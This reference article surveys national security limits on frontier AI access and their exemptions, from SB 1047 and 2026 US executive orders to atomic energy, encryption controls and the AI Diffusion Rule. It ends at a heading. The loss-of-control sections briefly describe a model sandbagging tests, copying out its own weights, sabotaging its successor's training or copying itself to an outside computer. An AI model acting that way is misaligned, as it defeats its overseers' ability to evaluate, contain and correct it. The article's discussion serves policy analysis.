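# National security limits on access to advanced AI, and who is exempted from them

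## What is restricted, on what grounds, and what counts as an exemption

National security limits on access to advanced AI are laws, government orders and company policies that determine who may build the most capable AI models, and who may use them and when, on the grounds that open access would endanger a state or its people. They mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence at the time.

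Almost no national security limit on AI access applies to everyone. When a government, or a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, keeps a model from the public, at least the company's engineers can still use it, and often some officials and a few chosen customers can too. An exemption is any arrangement, written or unwritten, that lets a person or body do what a restriction denies to others. Some of the largest exemptions are unwritten. For example, a developer's staff have access to their own unreleased model before anyone else, and they don't usually need anyone's permission to use it.

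### Training, weights, servers and unreleased versions

A limit can apply to training a model, possessing its weights, using it through the company's servers, or using a version the company has not released. People often confuse these, but a rule that works for one may have no effect on another.

During training, computers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Legislators who want to regulate training must define which training runs are covered before anyone knows what the resulting models can do, so they usually rely on the amount of computing power used. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would have allowed such training but required developers to give the state a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic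 harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against the threshold by pointing to o1, which OpenAI released shortly after the veto. It improved through a different style of training and more computing time spent on each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Training compute is also hard to count, since it is unclear whether work repeated after a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint should count twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies than models, using a measure such as yearly spending on research or computing. That only partly fixes the counting problem, since someone still has to set the spending threshold.

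Training a model produces its weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission and retrain it to remove its safety measures. Some developers publish their weights and cannot then recall the copies. The White House's August 2026 framework for early access to frontier models does not cover these open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it is poorly suited to Chinese models that anyone can download.

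How much this gap matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update put the lag behind the leading closed models at less than a year. If so, restricting a closed model would delay wider access to similar capabilities by months. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel is less sure of such figures. She also thinks that closed models are, for now, still better at the most advanced exploitation of software flaws.

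Most people reach a closed model through its developer's servers, where the company can check who is asking, keep logs, refuse a request or end the service. A government with power over the company can have it use these same controls. In June 2026, a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to turn off two models for all of its customers. Such limits are quick to impose and lift, but they don't work against someone who has the weights.

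Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own unreleased model inside the company, whether or not it later releases the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public saw it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons to worry about this stage. The models are the company's most capable, few outsiders have examined them, and they often run alongside the training systems, security controls and model weights. Staff may also have "helpful-only" variants, which lack the filters in the public version.

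*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found almost no governance of developers' internal use of AI. A year later, Delaney and colleagues pointed to laws in California and New York and an EU code of practice that address it. The two state laws require developers to describe their precautions and follow them, but set no minimum standard for those precautions. Outsiders still see little of this internal use, which is the concern behind *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

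### Three security arguments, and whom each would keep out

More than 100 experts contributed to the review by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the review sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as those on jobs. Security restrictions are based on the risks of malicious use and loss of control. Governments also worry that a rival state will gain, a concern that is not one of the review's categories.

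The misuse argument is that people could use a model to break into computers or make a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets, and RUSI's Hurel notes that the group used a commercially available model and added its own software. Restrictions based on this argument are meant to keep out attackers, but because attackers don't identify themselves, the restrictions in practice keep out everyone who hasn't been vetted.

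Defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find software vulnerabilities, which is also a reason to give some people access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", in which developers shape who gets a model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Low-risk abilities go to everybody, and developers actively promote them to defenders. Riskier ones go to defenders whose identity and competence the developer has checked, and the riskiest go only to a select few. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments keep access. Shutting out defenders is also risky, because serious attackers can use an open model slightly behind the frontier, steal a better one or build their own, while the hospital or water company they attack has nothing comparable. The scheme covers only cyber abilities. It is much less clear whether it would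 work for biology, since nobody can protect a population from a pathogen the way they can patch a browser.

The argument from rivalry between states differs from the argument from misuse. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump set the aim of keeping US "technical overmatch" against its adversaries. People who reason this way want to prevent foreign governments from obtaining the weights or using "distillation", the training of a cheaper imitation on a model's answers. But they want their own soldiers and spies to have the model as early as possible, because an unused model gives their country no advantage. The exemption for the state is therefore half the purpose of the policy, rather than a concession that needs a justification, as it is when the concern is misuse.

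Allies are hard to place under these limits because they are foreign but on the same side. Hurel expects American cut-offs to push European countries towards building their own models and poorer countries towards Chinese open ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If she is right, limits meant to hold back China could increase the use of Chinese models.

Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Delaney and colleagues describe how it might begin inside a company, with a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, tries to copy its own weights out, or sabotages the training of its successor. This argument does not depend on who has access to the system, so it supports keeping everyone from running it, or at least from running it with wide permissions, until somebody has shown that it stays under control.

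### Why loss of control doesn't excuse insiders

Here are two models:

1. A model that does what its user asks and can write working attacks on bank software.
2. A model that will try to copy itself to an outside computer as soon as it gets a decent chance.

Giving model 1 to a bank's own security team probably makes the world safer, because its effects depend on what the user wants. With model 2, the risk depends on which systems the model can reach and who is watching it, however good the team's intentions are. By that measure, the developer's own offices are among the worst places for model 2, because the training systems and the weights are there.

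Limits meant to prevent misuse may reasonably exempt vetted insiders, but there are no obvious grounds for exempting any insiders if the concern is loss of control. That concern is, if anything, a reason for limits that start inside the company, well before release.

Somebody has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, and the developer has the best tools for doing so. This supports an exemption for testing under close containment, but not for everyday use of the same model to write the company's code or train the next model. As a middle course, Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a report each time it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the deployment is safe.

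Even for misuse, the case for insiders is a case for particular people and not for an employer. Delaney and colleagues treat employees and contractors as a danger in their own right, since one of them could steal a model or turn an unfiltered version to an attack, perhaps with a foreign government's help. (Whether officials or executives might use exclusive access to gather power is a further objection, which critics of a state-led AI project pressed in 2024 and 2025.)

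### Kinds of exemption

States exempt their own agencies. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, the military and the intelligence services are to work with industry so that the most advanced models reach their staff "without delay". The oldest exemption is the developer's, which requires no formal approval. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it.

Other exemptions go to selected outsiders, including trusted partners, which are organisations that a developer, the government or both choose to use a restricted model early. The term has official standing in *Executive Order 14409*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers and the government are to choose these partners together. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges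 in corporate America.

For allied countries, Anthropic provided an example on the day Trump signed that order, when it widened access to Mythos and included European organisations. The example is imperfect because the company chose to give this access, and no treaty or regulation protected it. Research bodies can also get early access. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before the public release.

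A waiver suspends a restriction for a set time. Trump's memorandum directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including one that no supplier may be able to switch off an AI system the military relies on. An agency head may waive this requirement for up to one year where national security requires the relationship, and must report the waiver in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not limit renewals or require the reports to go to Congress or the public.

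### Five questions to put to every regime

The same questions apply to a statute, a letter from a minister and a company's private customer list:

1. Who decides?
2. By what published standard?
3. Who is exempt?
4. Who can review the decision?
5. When does it lapse?

They overlap with a test for the executive order that De Mooy (2026) proposed in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She also asks what the public will learn, which matters here mainly because nobody can review a decision they have never heard of. The government can publish a standard while keeping its methods secret. De Mooy notes that for decades export rules stated openly how strong an encryption product had to be before the rules applied, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

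Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", in consultation with other officials. Formally, the Director decides nothing else, because participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore lists as a gap that a major developer could decline to take part. In practice, De Mooy thinks, companies have probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires approval but companies do not release a model without it.

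The standard for restriction is a classified threshold of cyber ability. The administration had not published the framework built around it by 13 October 2026, when Conner was writing. Among those exempt, the government comes first, with up to 30 days' access before any trusted partner, but the order does not define a trusted partner. In August, De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and could find no criteria for joining them. Hurel contrasts this with the EU, where the AI Office may also demand access to models, but under powers set out publicly in the AI Act.

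There is little review under the order, which creates no right that a company or anyone else could enforce in court. An independent technical opinion might partly make up for that. The obvious source is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But it has stopped publishing its research, and its staff have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to former officials who spoke to the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

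The 30-day limit caps the government's head start over the trusted partners but sets no deadline for releasing the model to everyone else. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published by the legal forum Just Security, concludes that a model could therefore stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely. De Mooy proposes letting the developer release the model when the review period ends, unless the government names a legal power to hold it back and states its reasons.

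## Earlier cases: atomic energy and cryptography (1946–2000)

Before AI, the United States put national security limits on atomic energy and encryption, which civilians also wanted to use. Congress set the atomic energy limits and their exemptions by statute and assigned one of its own committees to supervise them. Officials imposed the encryption limits through export licences, which the courts mostly could not review, and had dropped most of the limits by 2000.

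### The atomic monopoly and its exceptions

After World War II, the US Army backed an atomic energy bill that it had helped to draft. Congress, and eventually President Truman, rejected it for giving the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the Manhattan Project's plants, materials and secrets to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

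The Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. It also owned every plant that produced the material, except research facilities that it judged too slow to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Scientists and doctors could borrow material in amounts too small for a weapon, but the Commission had to recall it from anyone who ignored the safety standards or used it for an undisclosed purpose. The armed forces depended on the President for access to weapons. He could order the Commission to deliver them, and he had to renew his consent to bomb production at least once a year.

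The monopoly also covered information. "Restricted Data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. The data was restricted even if no official had stamped it, whether it came from a government laboratory or a private chemist. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes the Act as the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting information. Passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

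Contractors and licensees could not give their staff access to Restricted Data until the FBI had reported on each person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had decided that access was safe. Congress exempted the Manhattan Project's people because they already knew the secrets, and let them keep their access while the FBI investigated them under the new law.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred any exchange of information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had worked on the bomb. Congress loosened it in 1951 with Public Law 235, which let the Atomic Energy Commission share some restricted data abroad if the President approved and the responsible congressional committee was told first.

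### Licensed firms and a committee with the secrets

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and run reactors under licence, but the federal government kept title to the nuclear fuel until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. A commercial licence could last up to forty years. The Commission had to refuse a licence to any company it believed was owned, controlled or dominated by a foreigner or a foreign government, and to any applicant if it thought granting the licence would be "inimical to the common defense and security". If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take the fuel back or run the plants itself, with compensation.

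A few lines near the end of the licensing chapter exempted the state's own work. Contractors building or running plants for the Commission needed no licence, and neither did the Defense Department for reactors that the President had authorised for military use. Foreign governments could now get material and data through formal agreements, in which they guaranteed security and promised not to use the material for weapons. The President had to determine in writing that each agreement posed no unreasonable risk, and the agreement then had to be submitted to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days before it took effect.

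The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from the same party in each chamber's group. The 1946 Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Defense Department for its atomic work. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* examined whether the committee could serve as a model for overseeing intelligence. Scholars had called the committee perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress. It saw restricted data that other committees could not and took part in decisions while they were still pending.

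The rest of Congress knew very little. Stuart Symington had sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, and its closeness to the Commission and the Pentagon shocked him. The committee's members wanted more nuclear power and more nuclear submarines, so they often pushed the Commission to go faster. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it the next year. The committee's history is good evidence that legislators can supervise a secret programme in detail, but they may not stay independent of it, especially when other members of Congress lack the facts to contradict them.

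### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first bombs, and then chaired the Commission's scientific advisory committee until 1952. In November 1953 William Borden, the Joint Committee's staff director until that year, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the following month. Little in the file was new, since security officers had known during the war about his left-wing associations and the Commission had cleared him in 1947. The Commission's charges now also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

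A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had pressed the case and received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers. The Commission both brought the charges and made the final ruling, which no court reviewed. In 2022 the US Energy Secretary voided the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

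Clearance rules exist to catch spies, and the board found that Oppenheimer wasn't one. His advice on a weapon had still counted against him, which gave other cleared scientists a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. This is a drawback of exempting insiders at an agency's discretion, because the people who know enough to object can lose their access for doing so.

### Encryption as a munition

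Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. US intelligence depended partly on intercepting and decoding foreign messages, and officials feared that if good encryption products spread, foreign targets would use them and their messages would become unreadable. The State Department therefore treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, though Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States.

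Much of the export policy depended on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily. The US government's standard for civilian use had 56-bit keys, of which there are 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many. Banks abroad and foreign subsidiaries of US firms could usually get the 56-bit version. They were easier to trust than an unknown buyer because regulators supervised the banks and the subsidiaries answered to a US parent company.

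In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which was meant to provide strong encryption while preserving wiretaps. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock the calls, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. This plan, known as key escrow, would give everyone strong encryption but exempt the state from its effects. Hardly anyone bought the chip. Its algorithm was secret, foreign customers did not want the US government to hold their keys, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip while blocking the government's access.

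The administration then tried to trade export permission for access to keys. From 1997 it let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products from which the authorities could recover keys. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998, the year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. It also allowed exports of stronger products to insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in several dozen countries, in addition to the banks and subsidiaries already allowed them.

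### Bernstein's source code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he needed one for the academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued after a long exchange of letters failed to establish what the rules covered.

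At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern what people may send abroad or release to foreign persons. Posting encryption source code on the internet where a foreigner could reach it now counted as an export. Printed books of source code were exempt, but the same text on a floppy disk was not, and the government reserved the right to restrict print that a scanner could easily read. Officials had 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. A refused applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), about the only way to get a court to hear the case was to claim a breach of constitutional rights.

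In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers express ideas in it much as mathematicians do in equations. When the government objected that code also makes a computer do things, the court replied that writing doesn't lose its constitutional protection because it also has a function.

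The court then applied three conditions the Supreme Court had set in 1965 for any scheme that licenses speech. The restraint must last only for a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression. The encryption rules failed because they had no firm time limit and no judicial review.

One of the two judges in the *Bernstein* majority saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive, according to Internet Library, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The opinion's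 reasoning applies poorly to free-speech claims about AI models, because nobody writes or reads a model's weights as text.

By the new rules of January 2000, the exemptions had grown until little of the restriction remained. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after one technical review, and anyone could put source code online after notifying the government.

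### The five questions applied to both

| Question | Atomic energy, 1946 and 1954 Acts | Encryption exports, 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commission, whose members needed Senate approval; the President on weapons | The Commerce Department with other agencies; the President in referred cases |
| By what published standard? | Definitions in the statute, plus a broad test of "common defense and security" | Key lengths for some products; otherwise US "national security and foreign policy interests" |
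| Who is exempt? | The military, the Commission's contractors, cleared staff and licensed firms | Banks, US firms' subsidiaries, readers of printed code and all users inside the US |
| Who can review the decision? | The Joint Committee, and courts on licensing | The department itself; courts only on constitutional grounds |
| When does it lapse? | Licences after forty years at most; Restricted Data only when officials release it | No set date |

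Both regimes combined exact rules with a phrase vague enough to justify almost any refusal. The Ninth Circuit thought the phrase in the encryption rules barely constrained officials. The phrase in the atomic energy rules was hardly tighter, but Congress had attached hearings, reports and waiting periods to it, so an official who relied on it could expect questions. Encryption exporters had few such protections, but the companies had money at stake and foreign competitors, and their lobbying probably did as much as Bernstein's lawsuit to end the controls.

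### Uranium, software and model weights

The atomic limits worked partly because uranium is physical. Inspectors can weigh it, a lender can take it back, and a plant that enriches it is hard to hide. Someone can share a copy of an encryption program and keep the original, and anyone who receives the copy can do the same. Frontier AI partly resembles both, since training a model takes buildings full of chips but produces a file that can be copied.

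Supporters of the atomic comparison tend to apply it to chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can detect, count and withhold computing hardware, and that very few companies make it. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a body for the most capable AI projects similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects nonproliferation as a model for AI policy, arguing that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread to contain, and that confining AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

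The disagreement is partly about what to control. Counting chips may limit who can train the next model, but it doesn't restrict access to a model whose weights are already public. The Commission's loans of material are a closer atomic precedent for closed models, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers also lets others use it without handing it over.

The atomic comparison is also misleading about ownership. In 1946 the state already held the plants and the secrets, so an exemption meant giving access to people outside government. AI companies built their own models with their own staff, and officials ask them for access. An AI "Manhattan Project", which some people have called for, would reverse this arrangement.

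The key-length limits support De Mooy's point that a government can publish a threshold and keep its methods secret, though many applicants still had to satisfy the vague test that Bernstein challenged. A similar threshold would be harder to apply to AI, because a seller can read a key's length off the product but nobody can determine a model's hacking ability by inspecting its weights. Testers have to try the model out, and the result can change when somebody gives it better tools.

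Limits on AI may still be needed even though the encryption controls ended without apparent harm. Strong encryption protected banks and shoppers, and its main harm was to reduce the intelligence the government could gather, whereas a model with hacking skills can carry out an attack. The encryption case is a better guide to what happens when foreign suppliers offer a substitute. American companies lost sales, while the people the controls targeted could get the product elsewhere. Restrictions on closed AI models face the same difficulty wherever an open Chinese model is nearly as good.

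## The first AI controls and the exemptions written into them (2022–2025)

The first American limits on AI were the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on chip exports to China. Chips are harder to copy than encryption software and easier to stop at a border. A year later the administration required companies to report their largest training runs, and in January 2025 it tried to control where the weights of the best models could go. Each measure included exemptions. In the same years, governments began to exempt their armed forces and intelligence services from new AI laws.

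### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Export Administration Regulations, issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau justified the rules by citing the chips' military applications. It expected China's armed forces to use AI for planning, logistics and electronic warfare, and China's security services to use it for mass surveillance.

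At a briefing six days later, officials described a broader aim, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). This argument from rivalry between states has no obvious stopping point, because a lead can always be larger.

One exemption, a Temporary General License, let exporters keep supplying certain companies in China that were headquartered elsewhere, to limit the damage to supply chains, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers*. Two factories in the same Chinese city could therefore face different rules depending on where their owners were based.

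A few months before the rules appeared, the Bureau had reportedly used a quicker method, sending some US chip makers notices that restricted their exports to China (Fenwick, *BIS Significantly Restricts Chinese Access to Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The notices applied only to the companies that received them.

Chinese companies could still buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries. In October 2023 the Bureau extended the controls to more countries and required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A year later it began allowing operators of data centres outside those countries to become "validated end users" if they accepted security conditions. These operators could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

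### The duty to report large training runs

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first federal measure to deal directly with the training of frontier models. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) required the Commerce Secretary to start collecting reports within 90 days from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

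Each company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

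Companies had to report, but they did not need permission to train a model, use it internally or release it. The reporting duty did cover models before anyone outside the company could use them, which is when a check is needed if the concern is loss of control. The chip rules had no comparable requirement, since they exempted everyone who trained models inside the United States.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies section 705 as the relevant part. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Bureau of Industry and Security had mostly used it to survey industries important to defence. The Bureau had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994.

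Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether the Act authorized the reporting duty, arguing in part that Congress wrote it to increase production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues thought this argument legally dubious. A request for information restricts very little, so the objection would have been stronger against a rule that let officials block a model. But Bullock and colleagues also thought that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

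The Commerce Department announced that reporting had begun by 29 January 2024. By July it had published no rule and almost no details, so outsiders knew the threshold but not what companies had to submit or what officials did with the information.

The order also contained exemptions. Commerce had to help write guidelines for testing AI systems, "except for AI used as a component of a national security system". The department also had to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers who bought access through resellers abroad. The Commerce Secretary could exempt a cloud company from those rules for a particular reseller, type of account or customer, for example where the reseller had good safeguards against abuse.

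### The AI Diffusion Rule and closed model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department released the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights and a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. A senior White House official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones (Defense One, 2025). But the administration also wanted to sell American AI, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails". Much of the rule's complexity comes from pursuing both aims.

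The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally refuse a licence for any destination outside a list of favoured countries. They controlled weights more strictly than chips because a smuggler needs thousands of chips to train such a model, but one stolen copy of the weights gives permanent access to its abilities.

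The control also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology. The Bureau warned cloud companies that they might be helping to break the law if they trained such a model for a customer whose parent company was outside the favoured countries and the customer then sent the weights to the parent's country.

Even so, the rule left most people's access alone:

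- A customer abroad could keep using a model through its developer's servers, because the rule added no restrictions on that kind of access.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States or a favoured country could store the weights almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries if it took specified security measures.
- Employees of such companies were exempt from the "deemed export" rule. Under that rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to the foreigner's country.

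Without the exemption for employees, an American laboratory might have needed a licence before letting a foreign engineer work with its own model. The Bureau included no nationality test in the exemption and trusted the employer to control access.

### Published weights

The rule did not cover models with published weights. The Bureau knew of no such model trained above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models for small companies and researchers outweighed their risks for now. The rule also let people train a published model further without the result being controlled, as long as the extra training used less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

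The weights of a closed model also needed no licence if the model was less capable than the best open one, even if the developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a model worse than one they could download. The AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) and the Energy Department were to judge which models qualified.

The exemption did not require the open model to be American. If a Chinese company had published a better model than any existing open one, some American weights would have become free to export. That made sense if the aim was to keep dangerous abilities scarce, because the Chinese model would already have made them widely available. But it also meant that a foreign competitor could narrow the American control by publishing a better model.

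### Favoured countries and caps

The rule's favoured group consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally receive advanced chips without a licence after certifying that they would not pass the chips on improperly. The strict limits on China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed in place.

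About 120 countries fell in between and faced caps on chip imports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) names India, Switzerland and Mexico among them. The favoured group included ten of the European Union's 27 members and excluded the other 17, including Poland.

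The Bureau said it favoured countries whose governments had measures against the diversion of technology and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that advanced the security interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion is vague enough that a country left off the list could not easily tell what it would have to change.

### The limits in numbers of H100 chips

The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI when the Bureau wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

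A buyer in most countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. Dividing by 15,824 gives 1,700 H100s, which matches the White House's own description of "up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). The same conversion works for the larger limits:

| Limit | TPP | H100s, approximately |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
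| Default cap for a country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A buyer running 1,700 H100s in one building at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, would need nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A buyer who took the full allowance every January would get there in the third year, by which time frontier models would have advanced further. A single honest buyer therefore posed fairly little risk under the exception.

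Small orders did not count against a country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Thirty separate companies could therefore together bring in 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's default allocation for three years. The Bureau required each buyer to certify that it was within the limit and excluded sales through distributors, but officials would still have had to notice if the companies were working together.

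The default cap itself still allowed a country to train a model above 10²⁶ operations. At the same 40 per cent, 50,000 H100s in a single cluster could train one in about two months. Officials expected frontier models to require much larger clusters by 2027 and wanted capped countries to remain behind the frontier.

Governments and companies could also qualify for more chips. Washington could double the cap for a country that gave it suitable security assurances. Data-centre companies from most countries could apply for the separate allocations in the table, which the Bureau had sized to stay about a year behind the largest clusters it expected. Companies from the United States and favoured countries could get a single approval for data centres around the world, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in those countries and no more than seven per cent in any other country.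 American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Outsiders could calculate most of these limits for themselves, unlike those in the 1990s encryption rules, but they had less say in how the Bureau set them. Export-control law let the Bureau put the rule into effect before taking public comments, and it also exempts such rules from the usual statutory route to court review.

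### Why the Trump administration rescinded the rule

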